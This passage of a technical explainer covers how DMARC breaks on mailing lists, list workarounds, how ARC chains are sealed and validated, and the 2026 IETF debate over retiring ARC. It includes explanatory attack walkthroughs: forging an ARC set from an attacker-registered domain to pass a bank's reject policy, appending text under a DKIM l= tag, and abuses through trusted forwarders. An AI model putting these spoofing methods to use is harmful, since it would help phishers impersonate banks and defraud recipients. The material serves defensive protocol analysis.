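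The change also directly affected Yahoo and AOL users who sent mail through other companies, such as newsletter services. Yahoo at first called it an experiment that might cause issues for "a small percentage of our users", in a statement quoted in MarTech's *Email Senders Stymied By Yahoo's Adoption Of Anti-Spoofing Measure*. It later said that about 30,000 sending services were affected. AOL acknowledged that some legitimate senders would have to change how they sent mail.

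*Yahoo to Expand Use of Strict DMARC Policy* acknowledges that the lack of notice made things worse. It says these uses were a tiny share of the two companies' mail but were long-standing and very important to the people who relied on them. Yahoo kept the policy for yahoo.com and, with four weeks' notice, extended it to ymail.com and rocketmail.com in November 2015.

### Workarounds and their costs

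In the first days, Levine suggested that list operators suspend posting from yahoo.com addresses and tell Yahoo users to get an account elsewhere. This protects the other subscribers but penalizes Yahoo users, who had no say in the policy. Martin and colleagues warn of complaints about unfair exclusion.

**Lists can leave messages unmodified.** If the list drops its tag and footer, the bank's signature stays valid and DMARC passes. Kucherawy recommends that lists put administrative information in dedicated header fields and send periodic reminders of the list's rules. But this removes features that people use. Some subscribers sort their mail by the subject tag, and some lists remove attachments or let moderators add comments. Kucherawy did not expect footers to disappear "regardless of what documents any standards body might produce". This approach also can't help an author whose domain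 doesn't sign its mail.

**Rewriting the header From.** The list can replace Alice's address with one in its own domain:

```
From: Alice <alice=40bank.example@lists.example>
```

"=40" is a code for the "@" sign. DMARC now compares the SPF and DKIM domains with lists.example, so if the list signs its copies, they pass however much it edits them. The IETF chose this method for its own lists after some experiments, because it satisfies DMARC and leaves the author recognizable. In Blank's (2026) message *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment*, the address of Trent Adams of the security company Proofpoint appears as tadams=40proofpoint.com@dmarc.ietf.org. Blank's address is unchanged, because the lists rewrite only addresses whose domains have a strict DMARC policy.

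Rewriting addresses complicates replies. The IETF's system sets up a temporary forward from each rewritten address to the real one. Levine says in *Issue submission* that this works "pretty well", but the list software has to support it. The forward can also bring back the problem in the second row of the first table. In *DMARC workaround breaks SPF on replies*, an IETF participant found that a reply to a rewritten address could fail SPF on its way to the author. Simpler systems put the list's address in the header From and the author's name in the free text before it, which can make it harder to reply privately to the author.

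The more serious problem is that a DMARC pass no longer provides any evidence that the message came from the bank. Martin and colleagues write that such changes may "to some extent defeat the purpose of DMARC itself". Bob's server can confirm that lists.example sent the copy, but must trust the list to have checked that Alice wrote the original. That check may be weak, since Kucherawy reported in 2011 that lists typically just compared the address in the header From with their subscriber list, a method he called trivial and insecure. A forged message that passed this check would reach Bob with a valid DMARC pass for the list.

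**Wrapping the message.** The list can send a new message under its own name and attach Alice's original. DNS-OARC, an organization for operators of the domain name system, chose this method for authors with DMARC-protected domains. Its *Mailing List Behaviour Change* explains that rewriting the header breaks cryptographic validation in nearly all cases. An original that the list attaches unedited can keep its signature. But Martin and colleagues found that many mail programs, especially on phones, had difficulty displaying such messages.

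DKIM's `l=` tag lets a signer cover only the first part of the body by giving the number of bytes signed. If Alice's 12 lines come to 480 bytes, the bank can sign with `l=480`. The list's footer starts at byte 481, so the body hash still matches. But the tag that the list adds to the subject would break the signature unless the bank also left the subject unsigned.

An attacker with a copy of Alice's message could also add a thirteenth line, "Please send this month's payment to the new account below", and mail it to the bank's customers. The signature would verify, the domains would align, and DMARC would pass. The tag also fails at its purpose for most modern mail. Messages in MIME format, which packages text, HTML and attachments as separate parts, have a closing marker, and text after it may not appear on screen. Lists therefore insert or rearrange parts within the message, which changes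 the signed bytes. Kucherawy discourages the tag, and Martin and colleagues report that signers seldom use it.

Two more remedies limit the consequences of a DMARC failure without preventing it. List software can ignore refusals caused by authentication failures, so Bob stays subscribed even though he misses the post. Standard error codes exist for such refusals, but DNS-OARC wrote that it had no way to single out those caused by DMARC. Receivers can also make exceptions for forwarders they know. Martin and colleagues expect this to be easier for large providers, because they see enough forwarded mail to compile a list of known forwarders. Kucherawy thought registering mailing lists was too laborious and unreliable to work at scale.

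### What RFC 9989 advises

The current DMARC standard gives advice to both senders and receivers. In IETF documents, a capitalized MUST NOT is an absolute prohibition, while SHOULD NOT allows exceptions for good reason.

Herr and Levine write that domain owners who publish `p=reject` MUST NOT rely only on SPF and MUST sign with DKIM. The DKIM signature protects forwarded mail, such as a bank statement sent to a customer's alumni address. Domains whose users might post to mailing lists SHOULD NOT publish `p=reject`. Owners who still want to should first publish `p=none` for at least a month, then `p=quarantine` for just as long, and compare the reports from the two periods. They should also tell users to stay off mailing lists or warn them that their posts may not arrive. This advice concerns domains like Yahoo and AOL, which have millions of personal accounts.

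Receivers MUST NOT reject a message solely because of `p=reject`. They have to weigh other evidence, such as the content and the domain's usual sending patterns. If they have no other evidence, they MUST treat the message as if the policy were `p=quarantine`, so Bob would find the list's copy in his spam folder and stay subscribed. The IETF's text is not quite consistent, since an earlier passage on the same question uses only SHOULD NOT.

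Herr and Levine write that few receivers take such precautions with indirect mail, and that few organizations consider how their policies affect their users' indirect mail. They think the advice is unlikely to change that. Receivers still frequently reject list mail with an unmodified header From.

Some members of the working group thought the advice pointless. In a message quoted by Santos, Richard Clayton argued that even SHOULD NOT was too strong, because lists had been coping with `p=reject` for nearly a decade and trying to help them now was "a snare and a delusion". He has a point about the lists, since according to RFC 9989 all mailing list software now has a way to rewrite the header From, and operators treat it as a fact of life. Rewriting gets the mail delivered, but Bob's server still can't verify that a list message came from Alice's bank. Developers tried to solve that problem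 with the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), a signed record of what each intermediary found when the message arrived.

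## How Authenticated Received Chain lets an intermediary vouch for what it received

SPF, DKIM and DMARC all pass when Alice's message reaches the list's server. DMARC fails when the list's copy reaches Bob's server, which cannot repeat the earlier check because it never receives the original text. Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) lets the list record the results of its own checks in the message and sign them.

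Mail servers already record such results in the Authentication-Results field, but that field is unsigned. *Recommended Usage of the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC)* (Jones and Andersen, 2020) notes that a subscriber's server will also typically remove any such field it finds on incoming mail. *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (Andersen, Long and colleagues, 2019), published as RFC 8617, defines ARC in terms borrowed from the collection of evidence. It calls a recorded result "testimony by a verifiable party" because no later server can reproduce it. The bank doesn't have to change anything for ARC to work. ARC is still an experimental protocol, and Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026) reports that the IETF was discussing its retirement in November 2026.

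### The three header fields

An intermediary that takes part, called a sealer, adds three header fields that form an ARC set and share an instance number, `i=`. The first sealer on the path uses 1, the next uses 2, and so on up to 50.

`ARC-Authentication-Results` holds what the sealer found when the message arrived, including the status of any ARC sets already on it. It has the same format as the ordinary Authentication-Results field, plus the instance number. A set has only one such field, so an organization that runs its checks on several machines has to combine their results.

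`ARC-Message-Signature` is a signature over the message as it leaves the sealer. It works like a DKIM signature, but the sealer must leave the ARC fields and any Authentication-Results fields out of `h=`, the list of signed header fields. The sealer should sign the DKIM signatures already on the message, so that any later change to them can be detected. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Revisiting Email Forwarding Security under the Authenticated Received Chain Protocol*, tested four providers and found that Gmail did this but Outlook, Zoho and Fastmail did not.

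`ARC-Seal` is a signature over ARC fields only. It has no `h=` tag, because the protocol fixes what the seal covers: every ARC set so far, in order. Let *R* stand for the results field, *M* for the message signature and *S* for the seal. The second sealer then signs this text:

*R*₁ *M*₁ *S*₁ *R*₂ *M*₂ *S*₂′

Here *S*₂′ is the new seal with its `b=` value still empty. The seal covers the body only indirectly, through the body hash in *M*₂.

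A later server can't change the list's "dmarc=fail" to "dmarc=pass" without invalidating the seal *S*₁. It can, however, throw away the list's whole set and start a new chain. Jones and Andersen concede that ARC does not prevent this, though the server then has to sign under its own domain. *ARC-Seal is meaningless security theatre* (Gondwana, 2017) disputed the seal's value before the ARC specification was published, and Andersen and colleagues list what the seal adds beyond the message signature as an open question.

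The seal also contains the chain validation status, `cv=`, which is the sealer's verdict on the chain it received.

| Value | What the sealer found on arrival | Where it may appear in a valid chain |
|---|---|---|
| `cv=none` | no ARC sets | set 1 only |
| `cv=pass` | a chain that validated | every set after the first |
| `cv=fail` | a chain that did not validate | nowhere |

### Sealing a message

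The list's server seals Alice's message in seven steps.

1. It checks SPF, DKIM and DMARC, validates any ARC chain already on the message, and keeps all the results.
2. It makes its changes, which here are the subject tag and the footer. If the list adds a DKIM signature of its own, it does so now.
3. If the newest seal on the message has `cv=fail`, it stops and adds no set.
4. It takes the highest instance number on the message and adds one. If there are no sets, it uses 1.
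5. It writes the results from step 1 into `ARC-Authentication-Results`.
6. It signs the edited message and puts the signature into `ARC-Message-Signature`.
7. It sets `cv=` to the chain status from step 1, signs the ARC fields, and adds the `ARC-Seal`.

A set therefore contains a description of the message before the edits and a signature over the message after them. In an earlier draft of the protocol, Andersen reports that many early implementations did not work at first because they validated and sealed in a single pass, which left no point in between to edit the message.

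A server may also seal a message it hasn't changed without harming an existing chain. One organization can add several sets, so the number of sets doesn't show how many organizations handled a message. In *Mailing list questions (DMARC, ARC, more?)*, an exchange from 2022, mail administrators discuss a list at isc.org whose messages had three sets, all from isc.org, because the software added one on each internal pass. One administrator calls this "redundant, yet valid".

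### Alice's message through a list and a forwarder

Suppose Bob joined the list with his old address, bob@alumni.example, which forwards to univ.example. The message now goes from the bank to the list, then to the alumni server, and then to Bob's server. Both intermediaries use ARC. The list adds its tag and footer, and the alumni server changes neither the text nor the return address.

The list adds this set, shortened here and with invented hashes and signatures:

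```
ARC-Authentication-Results: i=1; lists.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=bank.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=bank.example;
    dmarc=pass header.from=bank.example
ARC-Message-Signature: i=1; d=lists.example; s=arc26;
    h=from:to:subject:date:dkim-signature;
    bh=p7LwRz...; b=Hc2kVd...
ARC-Seal: i=1; cv=none; d=lists.example; s=arc26; b=T8yNqe...
```

The alumni server adds another:

```
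ARC-Authentication-Results: i=2; alumni.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=lists.example;
    dkim=fail header.d=bank.example;
    dmarc=fail header.from=bank.example;
    arc=pass
ARC-Message-Signature: i=2; d=alumni.example; s=fwd1;
    h=from:to:subject:date:dkim-signature;
    bh=p7LwRz...; b=Wn5sGu...
ARC-Seal: i=2; cv=pass; d=alumni.example; s=fwd1; b=Jx0bMa...
```

According to these sets, the bank's signature verified when the message reached the list but failed when it reached the alumni server, so it broke at the list or between the two. The body hash is the same in both sets, so the alumni server sent on the same 15 lines that left the list. The bank's signature, still on the message, has a different body hash, `Xk3vTq...`, computed from Alice's 12 lines.

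Real sets can be much less informative. *Malicious Modification* (Smith, 2025), a message sent to an IETF mailing list about DKIM, has one in its headers. MailChannels, which relayed outgoing mail for Smith's hosting company, DreamHost, sealed the message before it reached the list. The set has `i=1` and `cv=none`, and its time stamp corresponds to 17:38:19 UTC on April 16, 2025, the same second the relay logged the message. But the only check in its results field is `auth=pass smtp.auth=dreamhost`, which means that a customer called "dreamhost" had logged in to the relay. Because the field has no SPF, DKIM or DMARC result, a receiver could validate the set and still learn nothing about whether Smith's domain had authorized the message.

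### Validating the chain

Bob's server works through the ARC fields as follows, where *N* is the highest instance number.

1. It collects the sets. If there are none, the status is "none". If there are more than 50, the status is "fail".
2. If the newest seal has `cv=fail`, the status is "fail".
3. It checks the structure. The instance numbers must run from 1 to *N* without gaps or repeats, each set must have all three fields, and `cv=` must be "none" in set 1 and "pass" in all others.
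4. It verifies the newest message signature, *M*<sub>*N*</sub>.
5. It may also verify the older message signatures, from newest to oldest, until one fails. A failure here does not affect the status.
6. It verifies every seal, from *S*<sub>*N*</sub> back to *S*₁.
7. If nothing has failed in steps 3, 4 or 6, the status is "pass".

Each set has two signatures, and each signature can require a DNS query for its key. Alice's message therefore needs up to four queries, and a chain of the maximum length needs up to a hundred.

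All the ARC signatures on Alice's message verify, and Bob's server records:

```
Authentication-Results: univ.example;
    spf=fail smtp.mailfrom=lists.example;
    dkim=fail header.d=bank.example;
    dmarc=fail header.from=bank.example;
    arc=pass header.oldest-pass=0
```

Step 5 produces the `oldest-pass` value, which is the number of the oldest message signature that still verifies, or 0 if all of them do.

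Step 5 is optional because an older message signature is expected to fail once a later sealer edits the message. If the alumni server had added a line, *M*₁ would no longer match, since it covers the text as it left the list. The chain would still pass, because `cv=pass` in the alumni server's seal is a signed statement that *M*₁ verified on arrival. A message signature only has to remain valid until the next sealer has checked it. Bob's server can't repeat that check, so it has to trust the alumni server's result. The seals must all still verify, and they can, because they cover only ARC fields, which edits to the text don't change.

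Andersen and colleagues give an example of this. A message passes through lists.example.org and gmail.example to a third sealer, clochette.example.org. The third sealer finds that the list's message signature fails, with the comment "message has been altered", while gmail.example's message signature and both seals verify. It records `arc=pass`. The body hash is the same in all three sets, so the alteration must have been to a signed header field.

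### What a valid chain proves

According to Andersen and colleagues, a valid chain is evidence of three things. For the alumni server's set, these are that alumni.example sent out the message with this body, that it determined the recorded results when the message arrived, and that the message already carried the list's set at that point.

Bob's server can confirm only the first of these with a key. Andersen and colleagues state that the accuracy of the recorded results does not affect the validity of the chain. The list's server could write `dmarc=pass` without running any check, and every signature would still verify. A more exact definition is therefore:

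**A valid chain proves that holders of the sealing domains' keys signed the recorded statements in the order shown, and that the signed parts of the message have not changed since the newest sealer signed them.**

The definition does not even tie the list's statement to the text that Bob reads. A dishonest alumni server could take the list's set from Alice's message, attach it to a message it wrote itself, and seal the result with `cv=pass`. *M*₁ would fail, which step 5 permits. *S*₁ would verify, because it covers only the ARC fields. Bob's server would find a valid chain in which the list reports a DMARC pass for the bank. ARC leaves the receiver to decide separately whether to believe a sealer.

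The next table compares an ARC pass with other claims about the copy that reaches Bob.

| Claim | What it would establish | Result for Bob's copy |
|---|---|---|
| DKIM pass for bank.example | The bank signed this text, and the signed parts have not changed since | fail |
| DMARC pass for bank.example | The bank signed this text or authorized the server that delivered it | fail |
| ARC pass | Two sealers signed these reports, and the text has not changed since the last one signed | pass |
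| Authorship | Alice wrote these words | no check covers this |

An ARC pass does not turn the DMARC failure into a pass. ARC has no equivalent of DMARC's alignment rule, so lists.example and alumni.example need no connection with bank.example, and anyone who owns a domain can seal. Bob's server may accept the message anyway, and if it does, it can record the local exception and the sealing domains in its DMARC report to the bank. The bank would then see a message that failed both SPF and DKIM but that the receiver did not block.

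Adams and Levine write that ARC asserts only "a sequence of handling and observations" by those who took part, not authorship. It also doesn't show that a sealer meant the message for a particular recipient, so an attacker can replay a sealed message to many other people and the chain will still pass, as with DKIM.

### An intermediary that does not take part

A server that ignores ARC adds no entry to the chain. The effect depends on where the server is on the path and whether it edits the message.

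| Who does not take part | Chain at Bob's server | What the chain contains |
|---|---|---|
| The list, which edits the message | pass | one set, from alumni.example, with `dmarc=fail` |
| The alumni server, which changes nothing | pass | one set, from lists.example, with `dmarc=pass` |
| The alumni server, which adds a line | fail | one set, which Bob's server has to disregard |

In the first row, the chain is valid but of little use because the alumni server correctly records that the bank's signature had already failed, and no earlier record shows that it ever verified. In the second row, the useful result survives, but the chain does not show Bob's server that the alumni server handled the message. In the third row, the list's result is lost even though the list did everything correctly, because the newest message signature has to verify and the alumni server did not replace it.

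Wang and Wang observed this last situation in 2021 with Apple's "Hide My Email", which gives users a random iCloud address and forwards the mail to their real one. Their test messages already had an ARC set when they reached the service, which forwarded them to Gmail accounts. There, iCloud passed the set along without validating it or adding its own seal. It also replaced the address in the header From with one at icloud.com, so the message signature no longer matched and Gmail recorded `arc=fail`.

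A similar service, Firefox Relay, removed all the ARC fields and converted plain text to HTML before forwarding the message. Under RFC 8617, a receiver then finds no chain and the status is "none", as it would be if no intermediary had sealed the message. Jones and Andersen advise receivers to infer nothing from a missing chain.

### A chain already marked as failed

If a security filter between the list and the alumni server rewrites the links in the message without adding a seal, the alumni server finds that *M*₁, the newest message signature at that point, fails. It then adds a set with `i=2` and `cv=fail`, whose seal covers only that set, not the list's. Andersen and colleagues chose this exception because an invalid chain may have missing or duplicate fields, in which case two servers might not agree on what text to sign.

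No later server can repair the chain. Any later sealer stops at step 3 of the sealing procedure and adds nothing. Bob's server stops at step 2 of validation, before it has verified any signatures. It must treat the message as if it had no chain, so it is left with the DMARC failure and the bank's policy. The list's set still contains `dmarc=pass`, and its seal may still verify, but under the protocol Bob's server can't count the set as part of a valid chain.

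Andersen and colleagues also treat every error during validation as permanent, including a DNS failure. If the alumni server's query for the list's key gets no answer, the server has to mark the chain as failed, even though the same query from Bob's server might succeed a minute later. They explain that responsibility for the message "has been lost" once the chain breaks.

A failed chain is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Jones and Andersen write that signatures break for many harmless reasons, and they warn receivers not to infer a motive from the failure. They also say that a failed chain should not affect whether an intermediary delivers the message. The failure makes it hard to determine who altered the message, because no signature matches the last edit.

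### Two intermediaries that both edit

If the message takes the earlier path without the filter, but the alumni server adds the line "Forwarded by the alumni office" at the end before sealing, *M*₁ fails at Bob's server. *M*₂ and both seals still verify, so the status is "pass" with `oldest-pass=2`.

If both sealers reported honestly, Bob's server can work out where each edit took place. The bank's signature verified at the list but not at the alumni server, so the list made an edit. The list's message signature verified at the alumni server but not at Bob's, so the alumni server made one too. A receiver therefore has to trust every domain that modified the message, as a participant in *Mailing list questions (DMARC, ARC, more?)* puts it.

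Suppose instead that the alumni server adds no line but changes the travel budget from 9,000 to 90,000. Bob's server would find the following in each case.

| Finding | Alumni server adds a notice | Alumni server changes the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DMARC result reported by the list | pass | pass |
| Chain status reported by the alumni server | pass | pass |
| List's message signature, *M*₁ | fails | fails |
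| Alumni server's message signature, *M*₂ | verifies | verifies |
| Both seals | verify | verify |
| Chain status at Bob's server | pass, `oldest-pass=2` | pass, `oldest-pass=2` |

The ARC fields are the same in both cases, except for the values of the hashes and signatures. The body hashes show only that the body changed. Adams and Levine describe ARC as indicating that a transformation happened "but not what changed". No field in an ARC set holds the earlier text or a description of the edit. Bob's server would need one or the other to distinguish the notice from the altered figure. The designers of DKIM2 propose to supply this information by having intermediaries record their changes.

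## When a valid ARC chain should be believed

Bob's server finds that a message from Alice fails DMARC but has a valid ARC chain, in which the mailing list reports that DMARC passed earlier. The server has to decide whether to deliver the message based on that report. Jones and Andersen wrote their 2020 guide because the ARC specification lacks guidance on how receivers should use ARC results. The guide never got past the draft stage. The working group had already deleted its milestone for usage recommendations in February 2020, according to the history on the IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)* page.

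### Five premises

A receiver that delivers the message because the chain is valid relies on five premises:

1. The signatures that have to verify do verify.
2. Each sealer reported what it found.
3. Each sealer carried out its checks correctly.
4. Any changes after the reported DMARC pass were harmless.
5. No system that handled the message without adding an ARC set did anything that matters.

If all five hold, the message is in substance one that the bank authorized, and Bob's server can reasonably treat it like a message that passed DMARC. Cryptography settles only the first premise. Each of the other four can be false while the chain still validates:

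| Premise | How it can be false in a valid chain |
|---|---|
| Honest reports | A sealer writes `dmarc=pass` without running any check |
| Correct checks | The list's old software accepts a signature from a 512-bit key that a forger has broken |
| Harmless changes | The alumni server changes 9,000 to 90,000 in the budget |
| No important unrecorded hop | A server between the list and the alumni server adds a Reply-To field with an attacker's address |

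In the second row, the list is honest. Its software should have rejected such a short key, but Bob's server receives only `dkim=pass` and the bank's domain from the list's check. In the last row, the list's message signature does not cover Reply-To, so adding that field does not invalidate the signature. The alumni server correctly records a valid chain, but Bob's reply goes to the attacker.

Bob's server doesn't always have to trust every sealer. Let *k* be the number of the last set that reports a DMARC pass for the bank, and *p* the `oldest-pass` value (the number of the oldest message signature that still verifies, or 0 if all do).

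- If *p* ≤ *k*, Bob's server can confirm that the signed parts have not changed since sealer *k* signed them. It needs to trust only that sealer.
- If *p* > *k*, it has to trust every sealer from *k* to *p*, because it cannot check what they did to the text.

If the alumni server forwards the list's copy unchanged, *k* is 1 and *p* is 0, so Bob's server has to trust only lists.example, the sealer that reported the pass. If the alumni server adds a notice, *p* is 2 and Bob's server has to trust the alumni server as well.

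### A first sealer that invents a DMARC pass

Suppose an attacker wants Bob to believe that Alice has sent new payment details. The attacker has no access to the bank's servers or keys and has never received a message from Alice.

1. The attacker registers relay.example and publishes an SPF record and a public key for it.
2. The attacker writes a message with Alice's address in the header From.
3. The attacker adds a DKIM-Signature field that names bank.example but contains a made-up signature.
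4. The attacker adds the ARC set below and signs it with relay.example's own key.
5. The attacker's server sends the message to Bob, with an address at relay.example as the envelope sender.

```
ARC-Authentication-Results: i=1; relay.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=bank.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=bank.example;
    dmarc=pass header.from=bank.example
ARC-Message-Signature: i=1; d=relay.example; s=k1;
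    h=from:to:subject:date:dkim-signature;
    bh=u4ZdPe...; b=Ry8mCf...
ARC-Seal: i=1; cv=none; d=relay.example; s=k1; b=Lg6tXo...
```

All three results in the first field are false, but relay.example did make both ARC signatures. The next table compares this forgery with a genuine copy that Bob receives directly from the list.

| Finding at Bob's server | Honest copy from the list | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
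| SPF | pass for lists.example | pass for relay.example |
| Signature in the name of bank.example | fails | fails |
| DMARC for bank.example | fail | fail |
| DMARC result that the sealer reports | pass | pass |
| Chain status | pass, `oldest-pass=0` | pass, `oldest-pass=0` |

The list's tag and footer break the bank's real signature too, so a broken signature does not reveal the forgery. The results differ only in the name of the intermediary. A participant who signed as John made the same point in *What do do with ARC* (2024), a thread on the working group's mailing list. Because ARC cannot prove that anyone forwarded the message, the receiver can rely only on the intermediary's reputation.

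If Bob's server accepted every valid chain, anyone with a domain name could get a forged message past the bank's `p=reject` policy. Bob would be worse off than without ARC, because his server would otherwise have put the message in his spam folder or refused it.

The attacker can also send the forgery through an honest sealer, for example to Bob's old address at alumni.example. The alumni server finds a valid chain and adds a truthful second set, which records `cv=pass` and the DMARC failure on arrival. A receiver that looks up only the newest sealer would find a university's alumni office with a good record. But the first set is still the one that reports the DMARC pass, so *k* is 1 and Bob's server must decide whether to trust relay.example.

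The seal does identify who made the false report. Shal, writing on a DMARC discussion list, called this "subtle, but important". A lying sealer has to use a domain it controls, which makes it harder to escape a bad reputation and much harder to damage someone else's. This helps against an intermediary that wants to keep its domain. It does little against an attacker who registers a new domain for each campaign, so a cautious receiver has to give unknown sealers no credit, even though some of them are honest mailing lists that have just started.

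### Allow lists and trusted sealers

Receivers could have listed trustworthy intermediaries without ARC. According to CircleID (2015), people often proposed after the mailing list failures of 2014 that receivers simply accept mail from known lists. Smaller providers might have pooled their data for this, but they did not.

ARC makes such an allow list more precise, but the receiver still needs the allow list. Suppose Bob's server trusts lists.example and accepts whatever it sends. If a forger posts in Alice's name and the mailing list checks only that her address is subscribed, Bob gets the forgery. With ARC, the mailing list would report `dmarc=fail` for the forged post and `dmarc=pass` for a genuine one, so Bob's server could treat them differently.

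Microsoft 365 applies this idea by letting an organization's administrator name "trusted ARC sealers", domains whose reports the organization is willing to accept. According to CaptainDNS's *ARC moves to "Historic" status at the IETF* (2026), if a message fails DMARC after forwarding but one of these sealers recorded the original results, Microsoft's filter can let the message through. It then writes reason code 130 next to its overall authentication verdict in the header. This setting is useful to a company that puts a security filter in front of Microsoft 365, because the company chose the filter and has a contract with its operator.

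CaptainDNS reports that Google's forwarding systems add ARC sets, that Gmail takes a valid chain into account for forwarded mail, and that Apple's documentation for bulk senders describes ARC. Seth Blank, then a co-chair of the working group, wrote in January 2026 that Google and Microsoft tell senders in their help pages to seal messages they modify. That advice gets more mail sealed, but a forwarder that follows it cannot know which receivers will trust its seal.

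Adams and Levine report that even early users of ARC kept allow lists of intermediaries whose reports they always or mostly accepted, rather than building reputation systems that respond to a sealer's behavior. The lists worked between partners but "did not scale to the open Internet". Receivers also had to decide for themselves how many hops to honor and what to do when sealers' reports conflicted, so the same chain could help a message at one receiver and have no effect at another.

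In October 2024, a participant in the working group suggested that each user's mail system keep a list of the forwarders that user has set up, which he guessed would average fewer than ten per person. Bob could have listed alumni.example. Levine (2024), in *Discussion Thread for Issue 155*, replied that some mail systems have a billion users, mostly not technically sophisticated, and that too many of them are spammers trying to trick the reputation system. The proposal seems workable for a small university with a help desk, but Levine's objection is hard to answer for a free mail service.

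### Why a sender's reputation does not measure a sealer's honesty

Mail providers already keep track records for millions of domains, but Crocker cites an early warning that ARC "calls for a new assessment mechanism", because a sealer has a different role from the parties that mail filters normally assess.

The amount of spam a domain sends, which is how filters usually judge it, doesn't show whether the domain reports its checks accurately. The alumni server may forward a lot of spam because its users receive a lot, and still report every check accurately. An attacker's relay might send only a few messages, all with false reports, and a spam count would make it look more trustworthy than the alumni server.

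A receiver could instead compare the mail that comes directly from bank.example and passes DMARC with the mail that a sealer reports as having passed DMARC for bank.example. If the second group contains far more fraud than the first, the sealer's reports are doubtful. The comparison is imperfect because people may send different kinds of messages to mailing lists than they send directly. It also requires a lot of mail. Gmail may receive thousands of messages from a given list, while univ.example may receive a few from the bank in a year.

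The bank has no say in which sealers Bob's server trusts, so how well its `p=reject` policy protects him depends on how well his server chooses them. The bank may find out about a mistake only afterwards. Suped notes that the current rules for aggregate reports require receivers to give a reason when they depart from a domain's policy, but let them leave out any comment about ARC. Suped advises receivers to make an exception only if the chain is valid, the earlier results are relevant, and they have independently established that the signer is trustworthy. They should also keep scanning the content, because a message can meet all three conditions and still come from a hijacked account.

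### Attacks through trusted intermediaries

Two cases from outside the ARC debate show how attackers have used intermediaries that receivers had good reason to trust.

*Forward Pass* (Enze Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study of email forwarding security, describes an attack in which the attacker opens an account at a large mail provider, sets it to forward to the victim, and sends that account a message with a forged author. Some providers accepted such a message and forwarded it with the forged envelope sender unchanged. If the forged domain used the same provider for its own mail, its SPF record authorized the provider's servers, so the forwarded copy passed SPF and DMARC. The forged message passed even though the provider had made no false claim and the domain owner had published a normal SPF record.

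The EchoSpoofing campaign, which the security company Guardio described in 2024, abused a relay that Proofpoint ran for its customers' outgoing mail. Some customers had set up the relay to accept mail from any Microsoft 365 account, not just their own. The attackers sent forged mail from Microsoft 365 accounts they controlled, and the relay sent it on through authorized servers with the customers' valid DKIM signatures. Millions of forged messages in the names of well-known brands went out this way, and receivers could not have caught them by checking signatures.

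Both attacks exploited errors in how an honest intermediary decided what to accept, which corresponds to the third premise. They also show why a place on an allow list is valuable to attackers. Getting mail through a trusted sealer may be easier for them than building a reputation of their own. Adams and Levine warn that ARC gave attackers a reason to infiltrate or imitate trusted intermediaries and to route mail through permissive ones.

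### The argument over retiring ARC

In January 2026, Trent Adams asked the DMARC working group to take up a draft that would end the ARC experiment. The draft became the IETF document by Adams and Levine, which would change the status of ARC's specification, RFC 8617, to "Historic". That status discourages new use but does not require anyone to switch ARC off.

Adams and Levine accept that the cryptography worked and that intermediaries can publish a handling history that others can verify, but they argue that "verifiable history without reputation does not enable safe override of DMARC". They also argue that the missing reputation system will not be built. There are too many possible forwarders, and they change too often, for anyone to keep records on all of them. Attempts over ten years have not succeeded, and nobody is known to be developing one now.

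They found ARC useful mainly inside a single organization or a tightly controlled data center, where messages pass through several internal servers. The operator there runs all the sealers and can use ARC to check that no server changed a message unexpectedly. The last four premises are easier to defend there, because the operator can inspect each server and its logs. The draft would let existing users keep ARC for such purposes and for investigating problems, but advises against new deployments across the internet.

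The weak point in their case is that the draft does not say how many messages ARC rescued or how many forgeries it let through. It relies on what it calls widely reported observations from operators. Douglas Foster, quoted in Brotman's (2026) message to the group, objected that nobody had set up a process to collect data on ARC's uses and failures. He thought the proposed text assumed a consensus that the IETF had not established.

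Blank, speaking as an individual, made a similar objection at the end of January. He had seen evidence that major mailbox providers, particularly Google and Microsoft, had strongly adopted ARC and found it valuable. He hoped they would share data on its use and impact, and thought it would be a mistake to make the standard obsolete before at least trying to get that data. He also thought the same document should retire ARC and introduce a successor such as DKIM2.

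On February 1, after hearing from Richard Clayton, Bron Gondwana and others who had written to him privately, Blank said he was "more comfortable now" with retiring ARC before a successor appeared. The message gives no figures and does not withdraw his claim that large providers use ARC. What changed was his view of the timing. He set out three options:

| Option | Who spoke for it in the thread |
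|---|---|
| Give the DMARC group a new charter to conclude ARC | Todd Herr, Alex Brotman of Comcast |
| Close the group and handle the document another way | Alessandro Vesely |
| Retire ARC together with the publication of DKIM2 | Michael Hammer |

Hammer pointed out that DKIM2 had no public running code yet and saw no reason to hurry. He wanted a working group to hear data and arguments on both sides first. On February 6, Blank counted some support for the first option, limited support for the third and none for the second. Vesely later chose the second as the one that "does the lesser damage".

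The IETF chose the first option in April. The approved charter says that ARC "has enjoyed neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact". An earlier version published by the IETF also said that ARC was still gaining momentum, and that the evidence was believed not to support that momentum. The approved text leaves this out.

Blank and the charter give conflicting accounts of ARC's uptake, but their positions on its impact are easier to reconcile. If a few very large providers use ARC, it may affect a large share of the world's forwarded mail. These providers also have enough traffic to judge sealers privately. A small receiver sees the same signatures but can't judge sealers this way, and a small forwarder has no reliable way to earn the trust of all the large providers. So ARC can be valuable to Google even if it has failed as a way for any receiver to assess any intermediary.

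### ARC's status at the end of 2026

Under the new charter, the working group's only task was to agree on a document that would make ARC Historic, and the group would close if it had not finished within six months. The group's published milestone was slightly later, on November 30. The IETF (2026) archive shows that members spent much of July and August on the question, in threads such as "Whose reputation matters in an ARC chain?", "ARC for internal use" and "Static allowlisting".

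Adams and Levine published a revised draft on October 21. Suped reports that on November 14 the group's chair, Barry Leiba, proposed marking the draft "dead" and returning to ARC's status once DKIM2 is finished. Comments were open until November 30. When Suped updated its account on November 22, RFC 8617 was still Experimental, as it had been since 2019, and the IETF had not approved its retirement.

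Leiba's proposal would in effect return the IETF to the order that Blank first suggested and Hammer preferred. In the meantime, receivers would still need their own reasons to trust the sealers before believing a valid chain. Clayton's *What do do with ARC* (2024) described how DKIM2 was meant to reduce that need. Receivers would have to trust an intermediary only when looking for replayed messages or when they had a contract with it.

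## How DKIM2 records changes so that a receiver can undo them

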